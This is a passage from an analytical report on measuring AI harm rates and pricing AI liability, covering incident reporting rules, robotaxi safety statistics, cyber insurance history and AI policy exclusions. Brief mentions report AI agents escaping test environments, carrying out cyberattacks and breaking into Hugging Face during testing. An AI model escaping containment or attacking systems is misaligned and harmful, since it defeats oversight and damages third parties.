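California's threshold is much higher than Europe's. In California a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A pulmonary embolism like Winters's would not qualify, since only one person was hurt and nobody stole the model or lost control of it. In Europe, serious harm to one person's health is enough, even if the AI caused it indirectly. A similar case there could therefore appear in the official figures if the company learned of the injury and accepted that its model was a likely cause.

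These reporting rules won't produce a rate soon. California's threshold is so high that the state may receive few reports in a typical year, and a year without reports would be consistent with very different levels of danger. Europe's lower threshold should catch more, but a chatbot company seldom finds out what happened to a user after the conversation ended. The incident reports also don't have to include how much people used the model. Outsiders will see little of California's material, because the state exempts the reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. A proposed national incident database would put more reports in one place, but it would also need to collect figures on use to produce a rate.

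The reports can be valuable without a rate. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists several uses for them, including preventing repeats, discovering new risks, checking whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurance. Preventing a repeat takes a good account of one case, but checking a safeguard or estimating risk for insurance requires knowing how often the failure happens. So far regulators seem to be working more from individual cases than from rates. For example, according to an AI-written summary in the OECD monitor, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in early December 2026, after both companies reported that AI agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

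### Driverless cars and miles

Transport has long had a usable denominator. The AI Incident Database cites aviation as its model, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Driverless cars inherited the same unit, and it changes what one can conclude. At least six of the entries that Atherton listed for the summer of 2026 name Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, and two name its rival Zoox. Waymo also drives many times more miles, so the two counts reveal nothing about which is safer. (America's road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required crash reports from operators of driverless cars since 2021, and likewise warns that its counts are not adjusted for miles.)

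Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues, who work for the company, analysed 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver up to January 2025. They compared the cars' crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same cities, using police records and estimates of how far people drive. The Waymo cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists.

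Waymo later extended the comparison on its own website to 170.7 million miles, up to December 2025, and reported 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries, or 35 fewer than human drivers would have had. Those figures imply about three such crashes instead of an expected 38. With so few crashes, the count could easily have been one or eight by chance, but even eight would be a reduction of nearly 80%.

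Crash records are incomplete too, but here the gap is mainly in the data on human drivers. NHTSA estimates that American drivers don't report about 60% of damage-only crashes and about a third of injury crashes to the police, whereas Waymo has to report even very minor contact. A raw comparison would therefore make human drivers look safer than they are. Kusano and colleagues adjusted for this and concentrated on outcomes that are harder to miss, such as injuries and inflated airbags. The adjustment is an estimate, so the results for serious crashes are more reliable than those for scrapes.

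Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on the police. In 2024 Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with Swiss Re's records of human drivers, which covered more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Waymo had nine property damage claims, 88% fewer than the 78 or so expected for human drivers over the same distance, and two bodily injury claims, 92% fewer than the 26 or so expected. The advantage shrank by only about two percentage points when the study compared Waymo with people driving recent car models, which have better safety equipment. Liability claims mostly concern crashes for which the insured driver may be at fault, so they measure something somewhat different from how often Waymo's cars are in crashes of any kind.

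Waymo was involved in both studies, and a study by an independent team with access to the same data would be better. Still, this evidence is stronger than any available for chatbots. Critics can redo much of the work because NHTSA's crash reports are public, and two sources with different weaknesses give similar results.

A chatbot company could try to calculate a similar rate per conversation instead of per mile. It can count conversations exactly from its logs, but it would need to break the total down by subject because a conversation about chest pain carries more risk than one about a recipe. Kusano and colleagues made a similar adjustment for where the cars drove. Counting injuries would be harder. A car's cameras record a crash, but an injury from medical advice can happen days later in someone's home. The company can count bad answers, but to count injuries it would need to do something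 like follow up with a sample of consenting users or link conversations to hospital records with users' permission.

### How much use is enough?

Some harms are so rare that a company may not have seen one yet. Statisticians have a simple rule for deciding how much comfort to take from that. Suppose each trial has the same small chance *p* of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance of getting through *n* trials without any harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

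(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, a drug that harms none of 300 patients could still harm up to one in a hundred. If a medical chatbot had passed all 60 of Mount Sinai's written scenarios, its true failure rate on such scenarios could still have been 5%.

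RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths. The recent American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to do so. At the 2023 American rate of 1.26, the distance falls to about 238 million miles.

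A record with no deaths gives only an upper limit on the rate. Estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires about 96 deaths, because the standard error of a count is roughly its square root (1.96 × √96 is about 20% of 96). At the death rate of human drivers, it would take 8.8 billion miles to record that many.

By the end of 2025, Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles, short of RAND's figure of 275 million. Even if there had been no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would have been 1.76 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the human average. The fleet was adding about 44 million miles a quarter, and at that pace it would have passed 275 million in the summer of 2026.

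But Waymo's record isn't clean in the sense the rule requires. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was plainly not at fault, but anyone who leaves such crashes out of its record must also leave them out for human drivers, which lowers the human rate and raises the number of miles required. The national average also includes motorways and country roads, which have more deaths per mile than the city streets where Waymo did most of its driving.

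The rule depends on two further assumptions that matter more for chatbots than for cars. The first is that somebody would notice the harm. If one chatbot injury in ten comes to light, three million conversations without a known injury only rule out rates above one in 100,000, rather than one in a million. The second is that every trial tests the same system. Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially under the same brand name, and a developer that replaces its model every few months has to decide how much of the old model's record still counts. Strictly, none of it does, but in practice some of it has to count, because otherwise no frequently updated product could build up a safety record. There is no agreed way to work out how much.

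### Cruise in October 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, failed despite reporting good average safety figures. In September 2023, it worked with university researchers to publish a comparison of its first million driverless miles with driving by human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Its cars had 65% fewer collisions overall and 74% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury.

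On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise told journalists about the human driver and its own car's braking but left out the dragging. Staff played the full video in meetings with officials, or tried to, but a poor internet connection interfered and they did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found no proof of a deliberate plan to deceive. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were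 unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped all driverless operations two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November.

Cruise's averages were never strong enough to settle whether the regulators overreacted. A human driver caused the first impact and fled, and if Cruise's cars did injure fewer people per mile, taking them off the road may have led to more injuries. But Cruise's fleet had driven only about 5 million miles, and the company estimated in its recall notice that, without a software fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, 5 million miles without such an accident would have been compatible with a rate of one every 1.7 million miles, so the earlier record could not have revealed the fault. Engineers discovered the fault and learned what to fix from a single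 collision.

The company's account of the accident mattered as much as the injury, because crash rates for driverless cars are based on the operators' own reports. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. A regulator that discovers one such omission has reason to question the other reports, and therefore the crash rate calculated from them. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports, and another $500,000 to settle a federal criminal charge of filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

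## How do cyber insurers price risk, and do their prices reward security?

Cyber insurance covers a company's losses from data breaches, ransomware and other attacks on its computers, including the costs of lawsuits by people whose data the attackers took. Insurers have sold it as a separate product since the 1990s, according to Woods and Wolff (2024). When insurers began selling it, their records of past losses were about as patchy as today's records of AI incidents, so cyber insurance is a useful precedent for insuring AI.

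Governments hoped cyber insurance would make computers safer as well as pay for the damage. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to help the market grow. As Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, officials expected insurers to learn from claims which defences worked and to charge less to companies that used them. The market grew, but insurers still set prices mainly by a company's size and industry, and good security earns a modest discount at best. Insurers seem to have had more influence on security by refusing to cover companies that lack a few basic defences.

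### Building a premium

An insurer starts from the expected loss. If 2% of similar companies suffer an attack each year and the average attack costs the insurer $200,000, the expected loss is $4,000 per company. If 40% of the premium goes to profit and costs such as brokers' commissions, the other 60% has to cover the $4,000, so the premium is $4,000 ÷ 0.6, or about $6,700.

Some insurers price policies for small businesses this way. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) studied the formulas that insurers had filed with American regulators. One insurer, whose table Romanosky and colleagues reproduce in a presentation of the research, put the chance of a computer attack at 0.20% a year and the average cost at $49,800, which gives an expected loss of $99.60. It set aside 35% of the premium for costs and profit, and charged every customer $153,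 regardless of size or defences.

Larger customers usually get a formula with more parts. The insurer looks up a base rate for the customer's revenue, then multiplies it by a series of factors. Woods, Moore and Simpson (2019), in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, work through one insurer's prices for a retailer with revenue of $50 million:

| Step | Factor | Premium so far |
|---|---|---|
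| Base rate for the retailer's revenue | – | $5,225 |
| Limit of $1 million (the most the insurer will pay) | 1.00 | $5,225 |
| Deductible of $25,000 (the part of a loss the retailer pays itself) | 0.95 | $4,964 |
| Hazard class 2, out of the four listed | 1.00 | $4,964 |

Doubling the limit to $2 million would raise the premium by only 13%, to about $5,600, because few losses are large enough to use the second million. Moving from hazard class 2 to class 4 instead would nearly double the original premium, to about $9,500. Other insurers have a separate factor for industry. One charges accountants and farmers 15% less than its standard rate, and schools and healthcare providers 20% more.

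Many insurers then adjust the price for security. A Californian insurer in the same presentation asks whether the customer has a written security policy and whether it reviews the policy every year. Answering yes to both lowers the premium by 10% to 20%, and answering no to both raises it by the same amount. The retailer's premium could therefore range from about $3,970 to $5,960. It could save almost $2,000 a year by writing a policy and reviewing it annually, but that would cover only a small part of a security engineer's salary.

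### What insurers knew when they set the prices

Researchers can read these formulas because American states require licensed insurers to file them and show that their rates are not "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory". Romanosky and colleagues downloaded 235 sets of filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, covering 2007 to 2017, and classified what the insurers covered, what they asked applicants and what they charged for.

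In 56 of the 235 filings, the insurer explained to the regulator how it had set its prices. Many admitted having no reliable loss data. One had received no claims in three years. Another took its trend from ten years of fiduciary liability insurance (which covers people who manage money for others, such as pension trustees) because the policies had similar limits. Several had studied their competitors' rates and added their own judgement. Romanosky and colleagues translate this in their presentation as "We're using someone else's guess", but insurance professionals told them that the practice is common and appropriate.

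Of the 69 price schedules in the sample, 19 charged a flat rate, four of them with a rough adjustment for hazard. The other 50 started from a base rate, and 39 of those also used answers to questions about security. Since a small majority of the schedules took security into account, Schwarcz and Wolff overstate the case, at least for this sample, when they write that most insurers simply price on revenue and industry. Their complaint is better supported by how little the answers change the price.

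The best evidence on that comes from Woods (2019), *The Economics of Cyber Risk Transfer*, a doctoral thesis that draws on the same filings as the study with Moore and Simpson. That study started with 131 filings in California and kept the 26 whose formulas were flexible enough to compare. Woods found that insurers defined their security factors too differently to average them, but that a factor typically moved the price by up to 25% in either direction, often at the discretion of the underwriter (the employee who decides whether to offer cover and on what terms). One insurer asked ten security questions, and by Woods's reading a customer needed a good answer to all ten to get the full 25% discount, so a single new defence would earn only a fraction of it.

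A company's size affected its premium far more than its security did. Some insurers charged their largest customers 100 times as much as their smallest. This is reasonable, because a large company has more to lose, but it means that a company could save little on insurance by spending more on security.

The filings are limited as evidence because insurers can also sell cyber policies in a lightly regulated part of the market where they don't have to file prices, and large companies may negotiate terms that aren't in any schedule. Underwriters' discretion also means two identical companies could pay different amounts. If anything, discretion weakens the incentive further, because it keeps companies from predicting their discounts and planning around them.

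Woods, Moore and Simpson hoped to learn about losses from the prices. They searched for the pattern of losses that would best explain 6,828 prices from the 26 schedules, and concluded that the $50 million retailer has a 2.3% chance each year of a liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million. The method is clever, and useful if insurers know things that they don't publish. But it treats the price as a summary of what the market knows, and some of these prices were copies of other prices. Where that happened, the calculation recovers the original guess. (The three researchers acknowledge that markets can incorporate falsehood as well as truth.)

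Better data would take a long time to collect because incidents are rare, which is also why it takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show that driverless cars are safe. Woods cites an estimate that fewer than 0.3% of companies in most industries have a recorded cyber incident in a given year. He calculates that even if a security product halved that rate, a randomised trial would need more than 8,600 organisations to detect the effect. Attackers would also have changed their methods before the trial ended.

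### What insurers ask, and what they sell besides cover

Most insurers learn about a customer's defences from an application form the customer fills in. Romanosky and colleagues found that the forms had a median of 26 questions, and some had nearly 70. Insurers asked a lot about how much sensitive data a company held, but little about how it had built its network. They often asked whether a security policy existed without asking what was in it. Only one asked how much the company spent on security.

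Adriko and Nurse (2024), in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, collected 68 more recent forms through web searches and matched each question to three sets of security standards: the international standard ISO 27001, a framework from the American standards agency NIST, and the British government's Cyber Essentials scheme. The forms covered a reasonable share of the recommended defences but neglected several areas, particularly how a company governs its security and how it responds to and recovers from an attack. Adriko and Nurse assume that the standards describe good practice. Insurers at the time did not know what led to claims, which weakens any argument that they left out only the parts of the standards that were irrelevant to claims.

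Woods also interviewed or surveyed staff at nine insurers selling in Britain, who explained why they don't investigate further. Eight of the nine regularly used forms and seven held phone calls with the applicant's IT team, but only one regularly inspected premises. One underwriter said that insurers avoided asking questions because they were "desperate to get the revenue in". Another expected brokers to take "the path of least resistance", steering customers towards whoever asks least, so an insurer that demands a two-day inspection loses the customer to a rival that accepts a form.

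The same people said that technical defences might decide whether they offered cover, but one said these "wouldn't necessarily affect price". Several tried to judge an applicant's security culture from the phone call or by looking up the career of its head of security. They considered this important, but neither a regulator reading the filed formula nor a customer trying to improve could see how they did it.

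Insurers also sell or include services meant to prevent attacks and limit the damage. In *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (2025), Talesh, a law professor and sociologist, draws on interviews, observation and the industry's documents to argue that these services are "largely symbolic". American privacy law is a patchwork of federal and state rules, and companies struggle to know whether they comply. Tools from an insurer and its partner security firms give them something to show customers and regulators. Talesh also argues that government agencies and rating firms have come to defer to insurers' practices without evidence that those practices make anyone more secure.

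Owning security tools does not guarantee safety. Talesh quotes the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, which found in 2021 that organisations attacked through their cloud services typically had weak everyday security habits despite the tools they used. Still, interviews and observation are better for learning why companies buy a service than for measuring whether it prevents breaches. A service that is partly for show can still stop some attacks, and measuring how many would require comparing similar companies with and without it.

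### The ransomware losses of 2019 and 2020

For most of the 2010s, competition kept prices low. A 2019 assessment by CISA described a "soft market", in which new insurers had arrived faster than new customers. It cited a survey by a trade association of insurance agents and brokers in which nearly 89% of respondents reported flat or falling premiums in the first half of 2018.

Insurers priced cover for ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment, as a minor extra. In the 15 schedules where Woods and colleagues found a separate price for it, ransomware cover cost on average 15% as much as liability cover. At that rate, the retailer with the $4,964 premium would pay about $745 for it.

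Ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, which surprised insurers and led them to raise premiums steeply. Schwarcz and Wolff see this as proof of how little insurers knew about predicting or preventing such attacks, and the lower premiums charged earlier support their view. The risk rose too fast for insurers to keep up by adjusting prices a little at each annual renewal.

Insurers also became stricter about whom they would cover. According to hyperexponential's *Cyber Insurance Pricing Guide*, most cyber insurers now require three defences that used to earn a discount: multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), backups stored offline, and software that watches each computer for intruders. Hyperexponential sells pricing software to insurers and has an interest in making the trade look rigorous, but independent research in Sweden, which Adriko and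 Nurse review, also found insurers imposing security requirements on customers. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* says worried insurers helped make multi-factor authentication standard, though it dates their worry to the 2010s, before the ransomware losses. The attacks must also have persuaded some companies to adopt it.

A condition of cover can be a much stronger incentive than a discount. Suppose multi-factor authentication costs the retailer $10,000 a year. A 5% discount on its premium, worth about $250, would not persuade it to spend that much. But if no insurer will cover the retailer without multi-factor authentication, and its biggest client insists on insurance, it will spend the $10,000. Once the retailer meets all three conditions, however, its insurer gives it little reason to add a fourth defence.

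Tougher requirements could also leave many businesses unable to buy insurance at all, according to Mott and colleagues, cited by Adriko and Nurse. Those businesses probably have the weakest security, and their customers would then have less chance of compensation after a breach.

It is harder to establish whether the conditions reduced losses. An insurer can compare claims from customers with and without multi-factor authentication, but companies that adopted it early were probably careful in other ways, so the comparison would exaggerate its effect. A better study would follow the same companies before and after their insurer required it, alongside similar companies whose insurers had not yet done so. Insurers and brokers have the records for this, but they profit from being seen to make customers safer, so outsiders would need access to the data before they could rely much on the result.

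The stricter approach hasn't replaced the old one everywhere. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) found that most policies still encourage companies to manage the consequences of an attack. Policies for individuals seem even less demanding. *Insurance vs Digital Harm*, by Jain, Hrle and Woods, examined 50 American and British home and cyber insurance policies. The median cyber policy cost $99 a year. Its price depended on the maximum payout, and the paper found no evidence of discounts for people who used antivirus software or multi-factor authentication.

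### Lawsuits and the missing causes

Cyber insurance grew partly because of lawsuits. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people about breaches of their personal information, and people who learned that a company had lost their data could sue it. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs, compared with $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach and $170,000 on notifying people.

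Those lawsuits also give companies a reason not to write down what went wrong. A frank report on how the attackers got in and which warnings the staff missed is the most useful document for preventing another breach, but also for the victims' lawyers, who can ask a court to make the company hand it over. American law generally protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, which is called legal privilege. To use this protection, a company can have its lawyers hire the investigators and control what they write, or whether they write anything. Trout's example, in which investigators could not share their findings with the company that had been attacked, is an extreme case of such control.

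The insurer has much the same incentive, since it will pay for the lawsuit. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers may avoid collecting detailed information about incidents because plaintiffs could obtain it and build a stronger case. A detailed file immediately raises the risk of a larger payout, while any lesson in it would mostly help other companies, including some that the insurer's competitors cover.

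Suppose an insurer covers 50,000 companies and pays 1,000 claims a year averaging $200,000. Its payment records show the frequency (2%) and severity of claims, which is enough to set a base rate and stay in business. To work out a fair discount for multi-factor authentication, it also needs to know how many of the 1,000 attackers got in with a stolen password, and whether the accounts they used had a second check. If the claim files record only "unauthorised access", the insurer can't calculate the discount. Secrecy about causes therefore makes it much harder for the insurer to reward security, though it does little harm to the insurer's solvency.

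The secrecy weakens the case for leaving safety to lawsuits and insurance together. Liability is supposed to make companies careful, and insurers are supposed to tell them which precautions are worth the money, but liability can deprive insurers of the evidence they need to do this. How often this happens is uncertain, because there is no record of the reports that were never written. Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose facts they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

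Insurers have other reasons to keep data from each other. One of Woods's interviewees feared that sharing too much would help a rival steal business, and another worried that agreeing on security requirements might count as collusion. Compulsory reporting avoids both problems. Woods, Moore and Simpson cite research finding that breach-notification laws reduced identity theft by 6.1%, so mandatory disclosure seems to have helped even without better insurance prices. In 2022, twenty years after California's first breach law, Congress passed a law to make operators of critical infrastructure report cyber incidents to the government.

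### Will AI insurers do the same?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat this history. They argue that public records of AI harm miss too much and go out of date as the models change. Assessing an AI system takes expertise that most insurers lack. An insurer that pays for it has to recover the cost, and rivals in a fast-growing market can undercut that insurer by sending applicants a form instead. Schwarcz and Wolff predict that insurers will base premiums on a customer's revenue and industry, which is enough to keep the insurers solvent, and that developers will conclude that safety work doesn't lower their premiums.

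They concede that many AI harms are accidents and so should be easier to predict from past records than cyber losses, which nearly always involve an attacker who adapts. They think this will help only with narrow, established uses of AI, where a few insurers have offered performance guarantees for years.

One figure they cite illustrates the data problem. In a 2025 study by IBM, 13% of the companies surveyed had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no proper access controls for their AI systems. An insurer couldn't base a discount on the 97% without knowing the share among companies that had no breach. If 97% of those companies also lacked the controls, there would be no apparent connection between missing controls and breaches.

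The argument about the cost of assessment is strongest for ordinary businesses that use AI. No insurer will spend $15,000 testing a retailer's customer service chatbot to set a $5,000 premium. But a leading AI developer might pay a premium in the millions, which would cover months of expert testing, and an insurer can ask a chatbot the same questions thousands of times without the developer's help. Testing would not give the insurer a loss history, though, and there are only a handful of leading developers. The insurer would therefore have to rely on its experts' judgement for most of the price, much as the early cyber insurers did.

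Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) concludes that governments should regulate AI safety directly, starting by requiring companies to report harms and carry out audits. It was written after California chose a disclosure law, SB 53, over an earlier bill that would have made some developers liable for harm. Reporting rules would also help insurers. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) agrees that past data will be a weak guide to the most important AI risks, but expects better disclosure to let insurers price more risks. SB 53's reports will probably add little, since they cover only the most serious incidents.

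## How is AI liability being priced, excluded and self-insured?

Most of the insurance that businesses hold against AI accidents is cover that insurers did not intend to provide. A general liability policy covers injuries and property damage caused by a business, and if its wording doesn't mention AI, it will usually pay even when AI caused the harm. During 2026, American insurers have been getting permission to exclude AI from these policies, while a few specialists sell separate AI cover. OpenAI and Anthropic face claims larger than insurers will cover, and pay much of the cost themselves.

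### Cover by accident

Insurers call this silent cover. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it with the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers realised that their standard policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. They responded by excluding those losses and selling cyber insurance separately.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that more than 90% of insurers' potential losses from AI agents were in silent cover as of March 2026. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks, such as placing orders or changing software, with little supervision. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*), so it gains customers if businesses decide that their old policies are inadequate. The other contributors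 include staff of large insurers and researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all of them endorse every claim.

The direction of that estimate is plausible, but the figure is hard to check. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, respondents said they collect little data on how customers use AI. Insurers can't add up their potential losses from AI agents if they don't know which customers run them.

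The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, surveyed 600 businesses and found that more than 60% of medium-sized and large firms believed their existing policies covered generative AI. Many of these firms may be right, as long as their policies neither explicitly include nor exclude it.

### Writing AI out of the policy

Most American general liability insurers build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) lists three. If a gym's chatbot advised a member with a bad back to lift heavy weights and the member was hurt, form CG 40 47 would remove the gym's cover for that injury. It would also remove cover for a libel suit if the chatbot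 falsely called the member a thief. CG 40 48 would remove only the cover for libel and similar claims. CG 35 08 applies to the separate coverage for injuries and damage caused by a business's products or finished work. Under any of the three, the gym would still be covered if a member slipped on a wet floor.

It may be hard to tell what the exclusion covers. ISO's definition includes any learning system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". Lyons gives the example of a factory vision system that passes a whole run of defective goods. Few people would call that generative AI, but an insurer could argue that the system's "pass" result is a response.

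The Information, a technology news site, reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI, the most widely repeated statistic about exclusions. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. These figures don't show how many policies exclude AI, because insurers don't have to use the exclusions that regulators approve. AIG, for example, obtained the option to exclude AI but said it had no plans to do so.

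There is less data on how widely AI exclusions are used. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. That is a small number in a country with millions of businesses, although one record may not equal one policy. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) still described most insurers as silent on AI. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through general liability policies and errors and omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. Exclusions are becoming more common, but they don't yet seem to be the norm.

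Some insurers want much broader exclusions than ISO's. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover just because a plaintiff alleged that AI played a part. Other insurers cover AI claims, but only up to a small fraction of the usual limit. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers also narrow cover through revised definitions and application questions, which a customer looking for an "AI exclusion" would miss.

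CSIS overstates insurers' retreat in one respect. It reproduces a table that compares 14 kinds of AI loss with eight kinds of insurance, and points out that 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded unless the customer buys a special extension. But many of those gaps have nothing to do with AI. Employment insurance, for example, wouldn't pay for a patent dispute whether or not AI was involved. The table also comes from a 2023 analysis by the broker Aon, two years before ISO wrote its exclusions.

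In July 2026 ISO confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents, eleven days before OpenAI acknowledged that its own models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Cyber policies were written with human attackers in mind. If a policy defines a "user" as an employee or contractor, it may not cover damage by a company's own agent. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reported in August that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording.

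Brokers have been objecting to broad AI exclusions. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that in October the head of the broker Marsh warned that such exclusions would cause confusion and noted that there had been very few claims so far. A colleague argued that AI will become impossible to separate from the other causes of an accident. Marsh makes its money by arranging cover, but the argument is a good one. If an architect uses AI to check a calculation, then changes the design and the roof leaks, somebody will have to decide whether the leak arose out of AI.

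### Is generative AI insurable?

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association applied them to generative AI in October 2025 and found that it violated three.

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Result for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance and are reasonably predictable | Lesser or no problem |
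| Maximum possible loss | A worst case the insurer can afford | Violated |
| Average loss | A moderate cost per incident | Violated |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate a rate | Lesser or no problem |
| Information asymmetry | Customers who don't know far more about the risk than the insurer | Violated |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Lesser or no problem |
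| Coverage limits | A maximum payout that customers find worth buying | Lesser or no problem |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Lesser or no problem |
| Legality | Cover that the law permits | Lesser or no problem |

The association worries about the maximum loss because one piece of bad AI-written code could disrupt many companies. Information is a problem because an insurer struggles to verify how a customer uses and maintains its AI. Customers may then neglect safety once they have cover, and those with the riskiest systems will be keenest to buy it. The survey gives some support to the second fear, since firms that had suffered severe AI failures wanted insurance more. (CSIS lists loss frequency among the violated criteria in one passage. The association does consider it hard to estimate, but expects enough losses in the medium term.)

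The Geneva Association calls its ratings "inherently subjective", and its rating for average loss is the most debatable. CSIS illustrates that rating with losses ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada owed after its chatbot invented a refund policy to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. These are different risks, and an insurer doesn't have to cover both in one policy. An insurer that covers only refund errors by airline chatbots has a fairly steady average loss. It can also cap what it pays on each policy, though caps help less when thousands of customers claim at once.

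### What the specialist policies pay for

Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold a policy since 2018, aiSure, that comes closest to insuring an incident rate directly. Munich Re's experts examine an AI system, agree on an error rate with the client, and base the price on that rate. If the system performs worse than agreed, the policy pays for the client's financial loss without anyone having to sue.

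Suppose a lender uses AI to screen 100,000 mortgage applications a year and agrees an error rate of 2% with its insurer. The rate then rises to 3%, which means 1,000 more errors than agreed. If each error costs the lender $400, its insured loss is $400,000. The lender bears the cost of the first 2,000 errors. Applicants whom the system wrongly rejected receive nothing from this kind of policy, even for errors above the agreed rate.

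AIUC offers up to $50 million of insurance per customer and makes cover depend on AIUC-1, a safety standard it wrote for AI agents and arranges audits against. Its founders know the technology well. Fortune (2025) reported that one was an early employee of Anthropic and another was chief operating officer of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. But AIUC also has to sell policies, and a demanding standard turns customers away. Trout and colleagues answer that an insurer loses money when it approves a bad system, whereas an ordinary auditor usually doesn't.

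That answer depends on who pays the claims. Armilla, another start-up, sells up to $25 million of cover for legal costs and damages when a model underperforms, for example by making things up. An insurer can recognise underperformance only if someone has established how well the model should perform, so this cover also relies on testing. But Armilla is a managing general agent, which sells and runs policies for other insurers. Its backers, the Lloyd's insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital, will bear most of any losses from Armilla's mistakes.

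Testudo, which launched its product in January 2026, pays when someone sues a customer over its use of generative AI during the policy period. It also compiles data on such lawsuits, and counted a 978% rise in the cumulative American total between 2021 and 2025, though the starting number was small and the company sells protection against lawsuits. Because court filings are public, Testudo has something close to a claims history without waiting years for its own customers to be sued. But lawsuits, like complaints, miss many harms. They also usually start after the injury, while an audit can find a dangerous fault before it hurts anyone.

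Established insurers have also begun to cover AI explicitly. CFC added it to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, and Beazley asks customers how they govern AI before it will cover them. AXA XL's extension to its cyber policy covers only companies that develop or run their own generative models, so a gym with a chatbot built on ChatGPT probably couldn't use it.

These prices will be harder for outsiders to study than the cyber prices that Romanosky and colleagues collected from state filings. In August, Rosanes reported that no "admitted" product (one sold under the states' normal filing rules) replaced the cover that the exclusions remove.

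### Pricing one job at a time

Researchers have proposed several ways to price insurance for AI agents without a long claims history. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calculates a premium for each job from a log of what the agent did, who the customer was and what the agent could have damaged. The potential damage matters because a mistaken command that is harmless in a test database might be ruinous in a bank's database.

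Their formula first estimates what the insurer expects to pay:

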